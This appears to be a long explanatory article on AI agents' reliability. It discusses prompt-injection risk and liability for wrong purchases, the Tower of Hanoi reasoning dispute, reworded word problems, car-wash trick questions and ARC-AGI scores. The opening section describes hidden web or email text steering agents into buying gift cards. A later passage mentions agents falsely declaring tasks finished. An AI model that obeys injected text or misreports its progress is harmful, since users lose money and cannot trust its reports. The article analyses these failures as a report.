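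If a malicious email fooled an agent only 1% of the time, a user whose agent received one a year would probably be fine for decades. An attacker who sent the same email to a million agents could still expect to fool 10,000 of them. Millions of dots run on the same model, so a wording that fools one has a good chance of fooling many others. Attackers can also keep trying new wordings. If personal agents become popular, they will be a more rewarding target than they were in October, so a low number of thefts so far would be only weak evidence of safety.

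### Who pays for a wrong purchase

When an agent orders the wrong thing, the customer bears the loss first, because the shop has charged their card. Returning the item is often the simplest remedy, though it takes the customer some time and the shop loses the sale and perhaps the postage. Returns work for a jacket in the wrong size, but not for a concert ticket or a cheap flight that the customer can't cancel.

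Muse customers get some extra protection if they pay through Link, a wallet from the payments company Stripe that generates a single-use card number. Link covers lost or damaged goods and price drops, and offers free returns and a return guarantee on eligible purchases. The return benefits could help with many mistaken orders. The cover for loss, damage and price drops applies equally to goods the customer chose personally, and none of Link's protections is a general promise to pay for an agent's mistakes.

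US law protects customers from their agents' mistakes less than they might expect. Nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which software can form a binding contract even if no person reviewed what it did. The act lets people undo some errors they make while dealing with a shop's automated system, if the system gave them no chance to correct them. This rule probably doesn't cover a mistake by the customer's own agent.

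Federal law also limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorized credit card use to $50. This protects people whose card number has been stolen, but someone who connected a card to an agent and approved the payment would find it hard to call the purchase unauthorized. Matt Smith, who received the 72 eggs, checked out the cart himself. The approval screen protects the agent's maker as well as the customer, because it provides evidence that the customer agreed.

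The customer has a stronger case if the agent exceeded a spending limit. Suppose the customer allowed it to spend up to $50 without asking, and it spent $500. The customer could argue that the agent had no authority to make that payment, and could blame the agent's maker for not enforcing the limit. But the shop saw a valid card and had no way to know about the limit, so it has a reasonable claim to keep the money.

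Prompt injection makes it harder to decide who should bear a loss. If hidden text on a web page causes an agent to buy a worthless gift card, the person who wrote the text is plainly at fault but may be impossible to find. That leaves the customer, who gave the agent access to a payment card, the agent's maker, who knew that some attacks would succeed, and the card issuer, which processed a payment that looked normal. A customer can avoid most of this dispute by giving the agent a card with a low spending limit, which caps the loss.

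## The Tower of Hanoi dispute

An agent can fail at a long errand because the model can't find the right steps, or because it finds them but makes a mistake carrying them out. These problems may need different remedies, so it matters which one caused the failure. In June 2025, six researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study of reasoning models that fail at hard puzzles. It started a long argument about why the models fail, mostly over a puzzle called the Tower of Hanoi.

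### Three disks and seven moves

The puzzle has three pegs and a stack of disks on the first peg, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the whole stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With three disks, numbered from the smallest, the solution takes seven moves:

1. Disk 1 to the third peg.
2. Disk 2 to the second peg.
3. Disk 1 to the second peg, on top of disk 2.
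4. Disk 3 to the third peg.
5. Disk 1 to the first peg.
6. Disk 2 to the third peg.
7. Disk 1 to the third peg.

Moves 1 to 3 get the two smaller disks out of the way, move 4 shifts the largest, and moves 5 to 7 put the smaller ones back on top. Every size works like this, because the largest disk can't reach the third peg until all the others are on the second. If T(n) is the smallest number of moves for n disks, then:

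> T(n) = T(n − 1) + 1 + T(n − 1) = 2 × T(n − 1) + 1

One disk takes one move, two take three, three take seven, and n disks take 2^n − 1. Ten disks therefore take 1,023 moves and twenty take 1,048,575. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, but the method stays the same and is very well known. *An Introduction to Discrete Mathematics* (2026) opens with the puzzle as an example of recursion, and the solution almost certainly appears many times in language models' training data.

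### Four puzzles and two kinds of model

Shojaee and colleagues chose puzzles because they distrusted math tests, whose questions may be in a model's training data. Models did worse on the 2025 AIME, an American school competition, than on the 2024 one, although people did better on the newer test. This suggests that some of the older questions were in the training data. A tester can make a puzzle harder by adding pieces, without changing the rules.

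Besides the Tower of Hanoi, they used three others:

- Checker Jumping: swap n red and n blue checkers in a row with one empty space, by sliding forward or jumping over one checker of the other color. This takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- River Crossing: take n actors and their n agents across a river in a small boat. No actor may be with somebody else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- Blocks World: rearrange stacks of blocks by moving only the top ones.

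The researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning switched on and off, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with its non-reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size. It could write up to 64,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per attempt but couldn't run code. A program then replayed the moves and failed the attempt if any move broke the rules or the final position was wrong. The solution didn't have to be the shortest possible.

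On the easiest puzzles, the plain models did at least as well as the reasoning models and wrote much less. The reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty, but both kinds failed almost every time on the hardest. In its chains of thought, Claude often found the right solution to easy puzzles early and then explored wrong ones. It found the solution late on medium puzzles and never on hard ones.

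### Collapse and the length of the answer

On the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks. In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written largely by Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) objected that the models were running short of space to write out their answers. In someone else's replication, one model had stopped with the words "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here."

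The token limit alone can't explain the collapse. At Lawsen's estimate of 10 tokens per move, the full list of moves for 12 disks takes about 41,000 tokens, well within the limit. An earlier version of the comment put the maximum at six or seven disks, on the assumption that models had to rewrite the whole list at every step. Lawsen dropped that assumption and argued instead that models stop before they reach the limit.

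Shojaee and colleagues replied that the first wrong move usually comes early, around move 40 of 255 with eight disks and around move 100 of 1,023 with ten. This is a good answer because a model that abbreviates would leave a correct but unfinished list, not one with a mistake at move 40.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested the objection in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* by having Gemini 2.5 Pro solve the puzzle in stages, writing a few moves at a time and starting each stage from the position it had reached. Each answer was short, but the model still failed consistently at about eight disks or more. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, struggling with as few as four disks. They mostly made legal moves but went back and forth without getting closer to a solution.

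Working in stages removes the limit on length, but the model still has to get every move right. If it has a 99.93% chance of getting each move right and a single wrong move ruins the attempt, it has only about even odds of completing the 1,023 moves that ten disks require.

| Disks | Moves | Success at 99% per move | Success at 99.93% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 98% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 91% |
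| 8 | 255 | 8% | 84% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 49% |
| 12 | 4,095 | practically 0 | 6% |

Plotted against the number of disks, either column would look like a collapse, even though the model's accuracy on each move stays the same. A person who made one slip in a hundred moves would collapse at the same point, and nobody would conclude that this person can't reason. So a collapse alone doesn't show that a model can't reason.

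Shojaee and colleagues tried to rule out random slips by running DeepSeek-R1 without randomness, so that it always chose its most likely next token. Its accuracy still collapsed at eight disks. With the usual randomness it did slightly better, solving 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles. But a model without randomness can still be wrong at certain positions, and a single error is enough to ruin the attempt.

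"The Illusion of Thinking" contains better evidence that a constant error rate doesn't explain the failures. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with twelve. If its error rate were constant, the first mistake would come at about the same move in both.

### Less reasoning on the hardest puzzles

One possible cause is that the models reasoned less on the largest puzzles. They wrote more reasoning as the puzzles got harder, but began to write less near the size at which their accuracy collapsed, although they had plenty of tokens left. The drop was largest in o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, and smaller in Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

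Lawsen's objection is stronger here than against the early mistakes. A model may not try to work out a very long answer, which is different from being unable to. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues saw the same drop in Gemini 2.5 Pro and took it as a sign that the model judges the puzzle too hard for it to solve. Nobody has shown that it does this, but the drop appeared in several models from different companies.

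An agent that puts the least effort into the longest tasks is a nuisance to users whether or not it is able to do them, and a larger token budget doesn't help if the model doesn't use it. The agents on OSWorld 2.0 that declared success before they had finished had a similar fault.

### River crossings that nobody could solve

Lawsen's most damaging objection concerned River Crossing. Shojaee and colleagues had tested the models on puzzles with six or more pairs of actors and agents and a boat that holds three people, but a boat that size can take at most five pairs across. They had therefore marked the models as failing on puzzles that have no solution.

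The Apple researchers removed the impossible sizes in a later version but maintained that their finding stood, because the models already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 crossings. Claude typically made its first mistake at the fourth crossing, yet it solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, almost every time. Compounding errors can't explain why Claude did worse on the shorter puzzle.

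Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger river crossings are rare on the web, so the models had seen few examples. If so, the models depended on familiar material, which is a more serious fault than making slips. But the moves also differ in difficulty, since, as Lawsen points out, the next move in the Tower of Hanoi takes almost no thought, whereas other puzzles require searching through many options.

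The replication weakens the charge further. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only river crossings that have a solution. With a boat for two, it easily solved the small puzzles, including the three-pair one that the models Apple tested had failed. With a boat for four, it solved the puzzle for 100 pairs. The method is simple, since two pairs can cross together and one pair can bring the boat back until everyone is across, but it takes 197 crossings, and the model didn't lose track. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of crossings work.

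Within weeks of Apple's study, a different model solved most of River Crossing, which had seemed the clearest case of models failing at short problems. The early failures are therefore better evidence about the models Apple tested than about language models in general.

### Knowing the procedure and carrying it out

In one experiment, the Apple researchers put the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, so the model only had to follow it. The study's most surprising result was that the model's accuracy still collapsed at about the same number of disks as it had without the algorithm.

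A possible explanation, based on Lawsen's last objection, is that the models had already learned the method. Lawsen asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, and they nearly always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens. The full list of moves would have had 32,767 entries. Lawsen ran too few trials to give a reliable success rate, but the result isn't surprising, because the program is one of the most familiar in computer science.

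Shojaee and colleagues were not persuaded. They said a program for the Tower of Hanoi is probably in the training data, so writing one shows little understanding. They compared the request to a student asking to use software in a calculus exam, when the teacher already knows the answer and wants to see whether the student can work it out. This is a fair point, but it weakens their own use of the puzzle, because if models can recite the method, then failing to produce 255 moves doesn't show that they don't know it.

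They also repeated the experiment with Checker Jumping, whose solution is less well known, and supplying the algorithm again didn't help. But that algorithm was a search that tries moves and backs out of dead ends, so following it by hand takes far more steps than the solution has. Their algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi was recursive, so the model had to keep track of many unfinished subtasks at once. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) uses simpler instructions for that puzzle. The model writes the number of the move in binary and finds the last 1, whose position shows which disk to move. Move 12 is 1100 in binary, so the third-smallest disk moves. The Apple experiment shows that models couldn't reliably follow two sets of instructions, one of which took more work than necessary.

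*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) isolated the ability to carry out a plan. Models were given a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to each of many five-letter words. Each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning and no knowledge from training. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but without written reasoning, even Qwen3-32B, the best of the small models in this experiment, had the wrong total more than half the time within 15 turns.

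The models also became less accurate as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers varied the number of mistakes in the record of each model's earlier answers. Non-reasoning models, including larger ones, made more mistakes when the record contained more. Reasoning models in the Qwen3 family didn't, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong.

Reasoning models could also do much more in a single turn. Given many words at once, GPT-5 stayed at least 80% accurate up to 2,176 additions, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Large models that answered without reasoning first managed six at most. Sinha and colleagues conclude that people had mistaken failures of execution for failures of reasoning. They also point out that small gains in accuracy per step can greatly increase the length of task a model can finish. Going from 99% to 99.9% barely shows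 on a short test, but it multiplies the length of task a model can finish half the time by ten.

Adding numbers is a very simple stand-in for an errand, as they acknowledge. A model can also add the numbers in any order, whereas each move of a disk depends on the one before. But they are right that a model may know a procedure and still be unable to carry it out a thousand times in a row.

### A million moves without a mistake

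If each move is easy and only the length is hard, it should help to give every move to a fresh copy of the model. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, did this with 20 disks. Their system, MAKER, used gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model without a chain of thought. For each move it works like this:

1. The harness sends the model the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and nothing else.
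2. The model replies with the next move and the position that results.
3. The harness throws away any reply that is too long or in the wrong format, since such replies are more often wrong.
4. It keeps asking until one answer is three votes ahead of every other, then passes the new position to the next call.

MAKER made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. If a single reply is right with probability p, and the right answer has one wrong rival, the chance that the right answer wins a vote with a required lead of k is:

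> chance of the right move = 1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − p) ÷ p)^k)

About one in a thousand short replies was wrong. At that rate, a system that accepts the first reply has practically no chance of finishing the 20-disk puzzle. Requiring a lead of two votes raises the chance to about 35%, and requiring a lead of three raises it to 99.9%.

This is an absurd way to solve the puzzle, because it takes over three million calls to a language model and a short program does the same job almost instantly. But the result is strong evidence about the cause of the collapse. A model much weaker than those in the Apple study could make every one of a million moves, so the difficulty can't lie in any single move. The result doesn't show that the model could find the strategy, because the prompt supplied it. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish carrying out a plan from having the insight to make one, and they leave insight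 to later work.

Voting only corrects mistakes that vary from vote to vote. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026), a study from the Swiss university EPFL and Apple, applied similar voting to Checker Jumping. On the Tower of Hanoi, o4-mini was wrong at most 8% of the time at any position in puzzles of up to 12 disks. On Checker Jumping, the model chose the wrong move more than half the time at a few positions, so the wrong move won however many votes there were. GPT-5.2 with voting solved every puzzle with 14 checkers on each side, none with 15, and 96% with 16. Length had little to do with the failures at 15, which came from a position in that puzzle that the model gets wrong.

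Pushkin and Abbé addressed this by having the model look ahead. When the first votes disagree, the harness prompts the model for the next eight moves, starting both from the current position and from the one before, and counts votes among these longer forecasts. A bad move often leads to trouble a few moves later, so looking ahead gives the model a chance to notice the mistake. With this change, GPT-5.2 solved every puzzle with 13 to 16 checkers a side, and 80% of those with 17. The difficult positions also differed a lot between models, so a second model could probably catch many of the first one's mistakes.

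### Results for newer models

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, April 2026) repeated Apple's approach with nine puzzles, including Sudoku and Rubik's Cube, and six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. As in Apple's study, accuracy was high on small puzzles and then dropped abruptly on larger ones, often by more than 50%. More written reasoning didn't reliably help, and doing well on one kind of puzzle didn't carry over to others.

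They infer that the models rely on brittle shortcuts, since a model that really followed an algorithm should get worse gradually. But their own paper gives the formula for compounding errors in the Tower of Hanoi and notes that it produces a sharp collapse. A model that follows the algorithm with only rare slips would therefore fail their test of genuine reasoning. The lack of carry-over between puzzles is better evidence for their view, because slips alone wouldn't produce it.

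Neither this study nor Pushkin and Abbé's covers the models that lead in December 2026. Those models can complete software tasks that take a person a week, so they would very likely handle more disks before failing. But each added disk doubles the length of the puzzle, so even a model that makes a tenth as many mistakes gains only about three disks.

### What is left of the original claim

Shojaee and colleagues wrote that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning." Their evidence doesn't support a claim that strong. Some instances of one of the four puzzles were impossible, and another model soon solved many of the remaining ones. On the Tower of Hanoi, compounding errors can make accuracy collapse without any failure to reason.

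The evidence still supports the narrower claim that the reasoning models of 2025 couldn't reliably carry out a long series of simple steps in one go, even when given the method, and that they often reasoned less as the puzzles got longer. Lawsen's comment doesn't refute this, and the replication with Gemini supports it. Models may also depend on having seen similar puzzles, but the Apple study wasn't designed to test this, since it varied the size of the puzzles and not their familiarity.

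The public argument was mostly about broader questions than the puzzle. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, Marcus took the study as further proof that reasoning models can't be relied on to reason correctly about unfamiliar problems. Willison replied that the models were already useful to him whether or not they could solve the Tower of Hanoi, and Marcus answered that some usefulness doesn't justify claims that human-level AI is near. These positions don't really contradict each other. Someone who wants an agent to get them a refund can agree with Willison and still care about the result, because that errand, like the puzzle, takes a series of steps.

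Few errands need 1,023 steps, the number of moves in a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi. At 99.93% accuracy per step, an agent would finish a 318-step job, the average length for Claude Opus 4.7 on OSWorld 2.0, about 80% of the time even if it never fixed a mistake. Mistakes in errands are also easier to correct, since a customer can usually reopen a form. But as in the puzzle, an agent can know what to do and still fail to do it. In the OSWorld 2.0 expense claim, the agent had read the right rule and broke it hundreds of steps later. An agent that can explain a shop's return policy accurately may still fill in the form wrong, so its explanation is a poor test of whether to trust it with the return.

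Suppose an agent has to enter 300 receipts in an expense form. If the form accepts a file, the agent should write a program to fill it in, for the same reason that it should write one to solve the Tower of Hanoi instead of listing 32,767 moves itself. If the form doesn't accept a file, the harness can handle each receipt in a separate call and compare several readings of the total before entering anything. This suits receipts because each one is independent and reading it twice does no harm. The comparison has to come before submission because submitting three claims for one receipt would create duplicates.

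Voting won't help if the agent has misunderstood the policy, because every copy of the model is likely to misunderstand it in the same way. A harness also can't always split an errand into steps that need no history. In the Tower of Hanoi, the next move depends only on the current position of the disks, which fits in a few lines even for 20 disks. Planning a family trip may depend on a remark from last spring that one of the children gets carsick, and a copy of the model that sees only the current page will have no reason to avoid the mountain road.

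## Reworded problems and unfamiliar puzzles

The solution to the Tower of Hanoi is in so many textbooks that a model may have memorized it. The same doubt applies to any right answer. To check, a tester can change a familiar problem so that the memorized answer is wrong, or set a problem unlike anything in the training data.

### School problems with new numbers

GSM8K is a popular collection of more than 8,000 school word problems. In October 2024 Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, tested whether models could still solve such problems after small changes. Here is a problem of the same kind:

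> Sofia bakes 24 muffins. She gives 3 to each of her 5 neighbors and sells the rest for $2 each. How much does she earn?

Sofia has 9 muffins left and earns $18. A template keeps the steps and replaces the details:

> Omar bakes 40 rolls. He gives 4 to each of his 7 cousins and sells the rest for $3 each. How much does he earn?

Omar has 12 rolls left and earns $36, so a model that had memorized "$18" would fail.

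Mirzadeh and colleagues, most of them at Apple, made templates from 100 GSM8K questions, generated 50 versions of each, and tested 25 models. Changing the names made only a small difference to accuracy, while changing the numbers or adding steps lowered it more. GPT-4o's accuracy barely fell when names and numbers changed, but smaller models such as Gemma2-9B lost more. The researchers suggested that language models can't really reason logically and instead imitate steps from their training data.

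That conclusion is too strong for these results. A model that had only memorized the answers would have failed nearly every changed question, but the leading models all failed far fewer.

Some of the variation may also be chance. The researchers were struck that a model's score differed so much among the 50 sets of 100 questions, by over 12 points for Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. But suppose a model has an 85% chance of getting any question right. Its score on a set of 100 then has a standard deviation of:

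> √(100 × 0.85 × 0.15) ≈ 3.6 points

The best and worst of 50 such scores typically lie about 4.5 standard deviations, or 16 points, apart, so gaps of 12 or 15 points need no special explanation.

A better sign of memorization is that 21 of the 25 models scored higher on the original questions than on typical variants. But all 25 answered the same 100 originals, so if those happened to be slightly easier than the variants, most models would have scored higher on them even without having seen them before. The 21 results are therefore much weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be.

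The experiment with irrelevant clauses is harder to dismiss. Suppose Sofia's problem also mentions that six of the muffins are a bit smaller than the others. She still earns $18, but a model that subtracts the small muffins gets $6. Clauses like this lowered accuracy by up to 65%, even when the models were shown several worked examples. A drop that large can't be due to chance. The models had probably learned that every number in a word problem matters, which is nearly always true in schoolwork.

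The leading models now solve research problems in mathematics, so school arithmetic no longer tests them much. A more useful test is whether irrelevant details still mislead them in practical questions. In 2026, a question about a car wash became a popular way to check this.

### Walk or drive

In February 2026 a Mastodon user named Kevin told four AI assistants that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 meters away, then asked whether to walk or drive. ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Mistral all recommended walking, according to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026). The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash.

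Four days later the company Opper, which gives developers access to many models, published a larger test. Wunderlich, in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, reports that only 11 of the 53 models chose driving on a single run. Opper then ran each model ten more times:

| Right answers in ten runs | Models | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok-4 |
| 1 to 8 | 15 | GPT-5 (7), Kimi K2.5 (5), Gemini 2.5 Pro (4) |
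| 0 | 33 | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, all Llama and Mistral models |

Perplexity's Sonar model correctly answered that the user should drive on the single run, arguing that walking burns calories and that producing the food to replace them causes pollution. It then failed all ten later runs, where it made the same argument but concluded that the user should walk.

Opper also had 10,000 people answer the question by pressing one of two buttons, and 71.5% chose driving, which is about as good as GPT-5. Many of the others were probably in a hurry, since nearly all adults know that a car has to be at the car wash to be washed. A wrong answer to this question therefore doesn't prove that a person or model can't reason.

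Models do better when they write out their reasoning first. In May, the blogger chorrocks tried a similar question in consumer chat apps for *The Carwash Test, Part II*. GPT-5.2, 5.3, 5.4 and 5.5 all gave the same wrong answer, word for word, with reasoning switched off, but all except GPT-5.4 passed with it switched on. Claude Opus 4.7 also passed, while Qwen3.6-Plus failed in all three of its modes. These were single runs, and Sonar's results show how misleading a single run can be.

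The question has also become too famous to be a good test. Marina Danilevsky, a researcher at IBM, says in IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge* that models have since learned it. In a later poll by Opper, *I want to wash my car*, 36 of 49 models still chose walking, so not all of them had. But a model that now answers "drive" may only be repeating what people wrote about the question online.

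### The same trip for a different purpose

A tester can get around this by changing the purpose of the trip. Someone who wants to buy a gift card at the car wash can leave the car at home. A model that has merely learned to answer "drive" will do so again, but one that understands the first question should change its answer.

In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 100 pairs of questions like this. In one pair, replacing "couch" with "lamp" changes the right answer, because a lamp is light enough to carry. Each pair has a demanding option, such as driving, that is right in one version and unnecessary in the other. Human raters checked every pair, and ten models answered each question seven times. The table shows how often some of the models chose the demanding option.

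| | When it was necessary | When it was unnecessary |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% |

Claude Opus 4.6 has a perfect score in the first column, but the second column shows that it was sometimes just being cautious. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro distinguished the two versions as well as the raters did. The raters had an advantage because Li and colleagues kept only the pairs on which most raters agreed.

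The models still did worst when the user had to bring an object on the trip. When the user wanted new tires from a shop across the street, the average model recommended driving only 46% of the time. The test used the versions available in July 2026, five months after the original question became famous, so learning that question had not taught the models to notice when an object had to come along.

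In another experiment, the researchers varied the distance to the car wash from 10 meters to 100 kilometers. Distance shouldn't matter, because the car has to be there in any case. Yet six of seven open models favored walking at short distances and switched to driving only between 200 meters and 3 kilometers. The need to bring the car made driving more likely, but a short distance could outweigh it.

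### Noticing a problem and carrying on

Models often fail to use facts they have learned. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 1,145 questions about plans that can't work, such as filling up a battery-electric car at a petrol station. The questions also included numbers that invite a calculation. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, but it pointed out the problem and declined to go ahead only 54.8% of the time. GPT-5.5 did so 45.5% of the time. The models did worse when a question contained more irrelevant numbers, much as in the muffin problem.

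These rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, because Wu and colleagues deliberately selected questions that models got wrong. A more informative result is that even when GLM-5.1 recognized that a plan was impossible, it went along with it 86.2% of the time. Models could often supply the relevant fact when the researchers asked about it on its own, without the misleading task.

Wu and colleagues also found that a simple change to the prompt greatly reduced the failures. But all their questions contain traps, so a model that treated every question as a trap would also score well. Li and colleagues tested several such prompts on their pairs, and they hardly helped. One made DeepSeek R1 choose the demanding option far more often when it was unnecessary.

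People often don't state the purpose of an errand. Suppose a user has a flight at six in the morning and tells an agent to book the cheapest hotel near the airport for the night before. The agent finds a room for $60, but the hotel's shuttle doesn't start running until seven. The user never said they needed the hotel in order to catch the flight, because any person would know that. The EverydayBench agent that never looked up Asheville's rental rules made a similar mistake.

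An overly cautious agent can complete an errand but waste the user's money, as when it hires a van to collect a lamp. A user can prevent some of these mistakes by stating the purpose of the request, such as "I have to be at the terminal by four." In the experiment by Li and colleagues, stating the missing fact helped the weaker models most. But deciding which facts to state is part of the effort the user hoped to avoid.

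### A small grid puzzle

Everyday questions always resemble something in the training data. In 2019 the researcher François Chollet introduced a test called ARC, now ARC-AGI, whose puzzles each have their own rule. The solver sees a few examples of grids before and after a change, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. Here is a very small puzzle of this kind, with numbers for colors and dots for empty cells:

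```
          Example 1    Example 2    Test

Before    1 . .        . . .        4 . .
          . . .        . 2 .        5 5 .
          . . .        3 . .        . . 6

After     . . 1        . . .        ? ? ?
          . . .        . 2 .        ? ? ?
          . . .        . . 3        ? ? ?
```

In the first example, the 1 moves from the top left to the top right. This could happen by sliding everything to the right, turning the grid clockwise, or mirroring it from left to right. In the second example, the 2 stays in the middle, which rules out sliding. The 3 ends up at the bottom right, but a clockwise turn would take it to the top left, so only mirroring fits both examples. Mirroring the test grid moves the 4 to the top right, the pair of 5s one cell to the right, and the 6 to the bottom left.

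Real ARC puzzles are larger and have stranger rules, but the method is the same. The solver has to find a rule that fits every example, so no single fact from the training data gives the answer. A model may still have an advantage if it was trained on thousands of puzzles about mirrors and sliding.

### Three versions

| Version | Released | What the solver does | How scores rose |
|---|---|---|---|
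| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | Works out a rule from example grids | Below 20% until 2024, when the competition winner scored 55.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | The same, with harder combinations of rules | Competition winners scored 24.03% in 2025 and 91.25% in 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Plays a game without instructions | 99.9% in September 2026, in a harness that keeps the model's reasoning |

The ARC Prize Foundation now runs the tests, along with yearly competitions. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the three versions, says that ARC-AGI-2 came after OpenAI's reasoning model o3 made a breakthrough on the first version. Competitors can use only a little computing power. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* gives a limit of $50 for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each, so the high scores on ARC-AGI-2 can't be due to enormous spending on each puzzle. The limit doesn't cover training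 the models beforehand.

ARC-AGI-3 was the first major change of format since 2019. The player faces a simple turn-based game and must find out by experiment what each action does and what counts as winning. For example, a player might press a button, see a block move, and learn three moves later that the block opens a door. Later levels build on the rules learned in earlier ones. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on the previous year, explains that the scoring compares how many actions people and AI need, because fewer actions mean faster learning.

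Counting actions matters because a program can get through many levels by trying everything. Before the full release, *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) tested a program that maps the states it has visited and systematically explores the rest. Without any training, it solved a median of 30 of the 52 preview levels and easily beat agents built on leading language models.

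### The score depends on the harness

In July 2026, OpenAI blamed the official harness for GPT-5.6 Sol's poor results on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a harness that keeps the model's reasoning from one move to the next and condenses it when it gets too long. With these settings, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

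In August, NVIDIA (2026) reported that its agent system had raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%. On 3 September the foundation published scores for GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses. The standard harness keeps only the notes that the model writes, while the other, a provider adapter, also keeps its reasoning. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the scores that the foundation released for newer models on 4 December.

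| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not given |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that people can solve all of the games, though this doesn't necessarily mean that any one person solved them all. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels, so it can't have relied on trying every option.

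Its best run cost about $19,000 for the whole test, far more than a competition entry. In the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra cost less to run when it reasoned harder. It scored 62.7% for about $26,000 at its highest setting, but 38.6% at a medium setting, where the cost rose to $48,000 because it needed many more moves.

Whether the provider adapter is a fair test depends on what the score is for. The standard harness lets the foundation compare companies on equal terms. But a person playing the game would remember why they made the last move, and the agents customers buy will normally come with their makers' own harnesses. Keeping a model's earlier reasoning helps with many tasks and gives it no hints about these games, so it is hard to dismiss the higher scores as the result of tailoring the harness to the games.

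### General reasoning or practice

The best evidence for general reasoning is GPT-6 Astra's efficiency in unfamiliar games. The foundation also observed that the model wrote down the rules of each game in its own compact shorthand and used them to plan. Someone who understood the game would do this, but a model that had memorized solutions to other games would have little use for it.

There is evidence that practice helps explain scores on the older versions of ARC-AGI. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the third version, warns that developers can overfit even carefully made puzzles by creating training data aimed at the test. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde describes training a very small model from scratch in an hour and a half, using only ARC puzzles. It scored 44% on the first version, where, Vakde notes, every concept in the test puzzles also appears in the training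 puzzles. The same approach scored only 7% on ARC-AGI-2. A model with no general knowledge can therefore get a respectable score on a test whose concepts it has practiced, yet do poorly on a harder test in the same format.

Some of the competition entries are also highly specialized. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3. It combined a compressed open model with separate agents that write and check small programs, files of confirmed and rejected rules, and additional training. Frieder concludes that no single component explains the result. The system did have to work out the rules of each new game, since Frieder didn't train it on the test games. But people had thought hard about how it should do this, and none of that work would help it with an everyday task such as returning a jacket.

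Both explanations are probably partly right. Practice on similar puzzles can teach a model a general habit, such as testing one guess at a time, and that habit may be what it needs for a new game. It is still unclear how much a game can differ from the practice puzzles before the habit stops working.

A new version of the test could help answer this if the foundation tried it on models that developers had finished training before anyone outside had seen the new puzzles. Those puzzles would have to be as hard for people as the old ones. If the models did about equally well on both, their skill would be general. If they did much worse on the new puzzles, and later models caught up as soon as developers had examples to train on, practice would be the better explanation. A drop in scores alone wouldn't answer the question, because each version so far has been designed to be harder.

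ARC-AGI-4, which the foundation hopes to launch in early 2027, won't be a clean test of this kind either, since it is meant to require inventing new ideas. It may not stay unsolved for long. The first version went unsolved for about five years. It took 21 months for competitors to pass 85% on the second, and little more than five months for GPT-6 Astra to score 99.9% on the third. In March 2026, the paper on ARC-AGI-3 described it as the only general test of agents that AI had not yet mastered.

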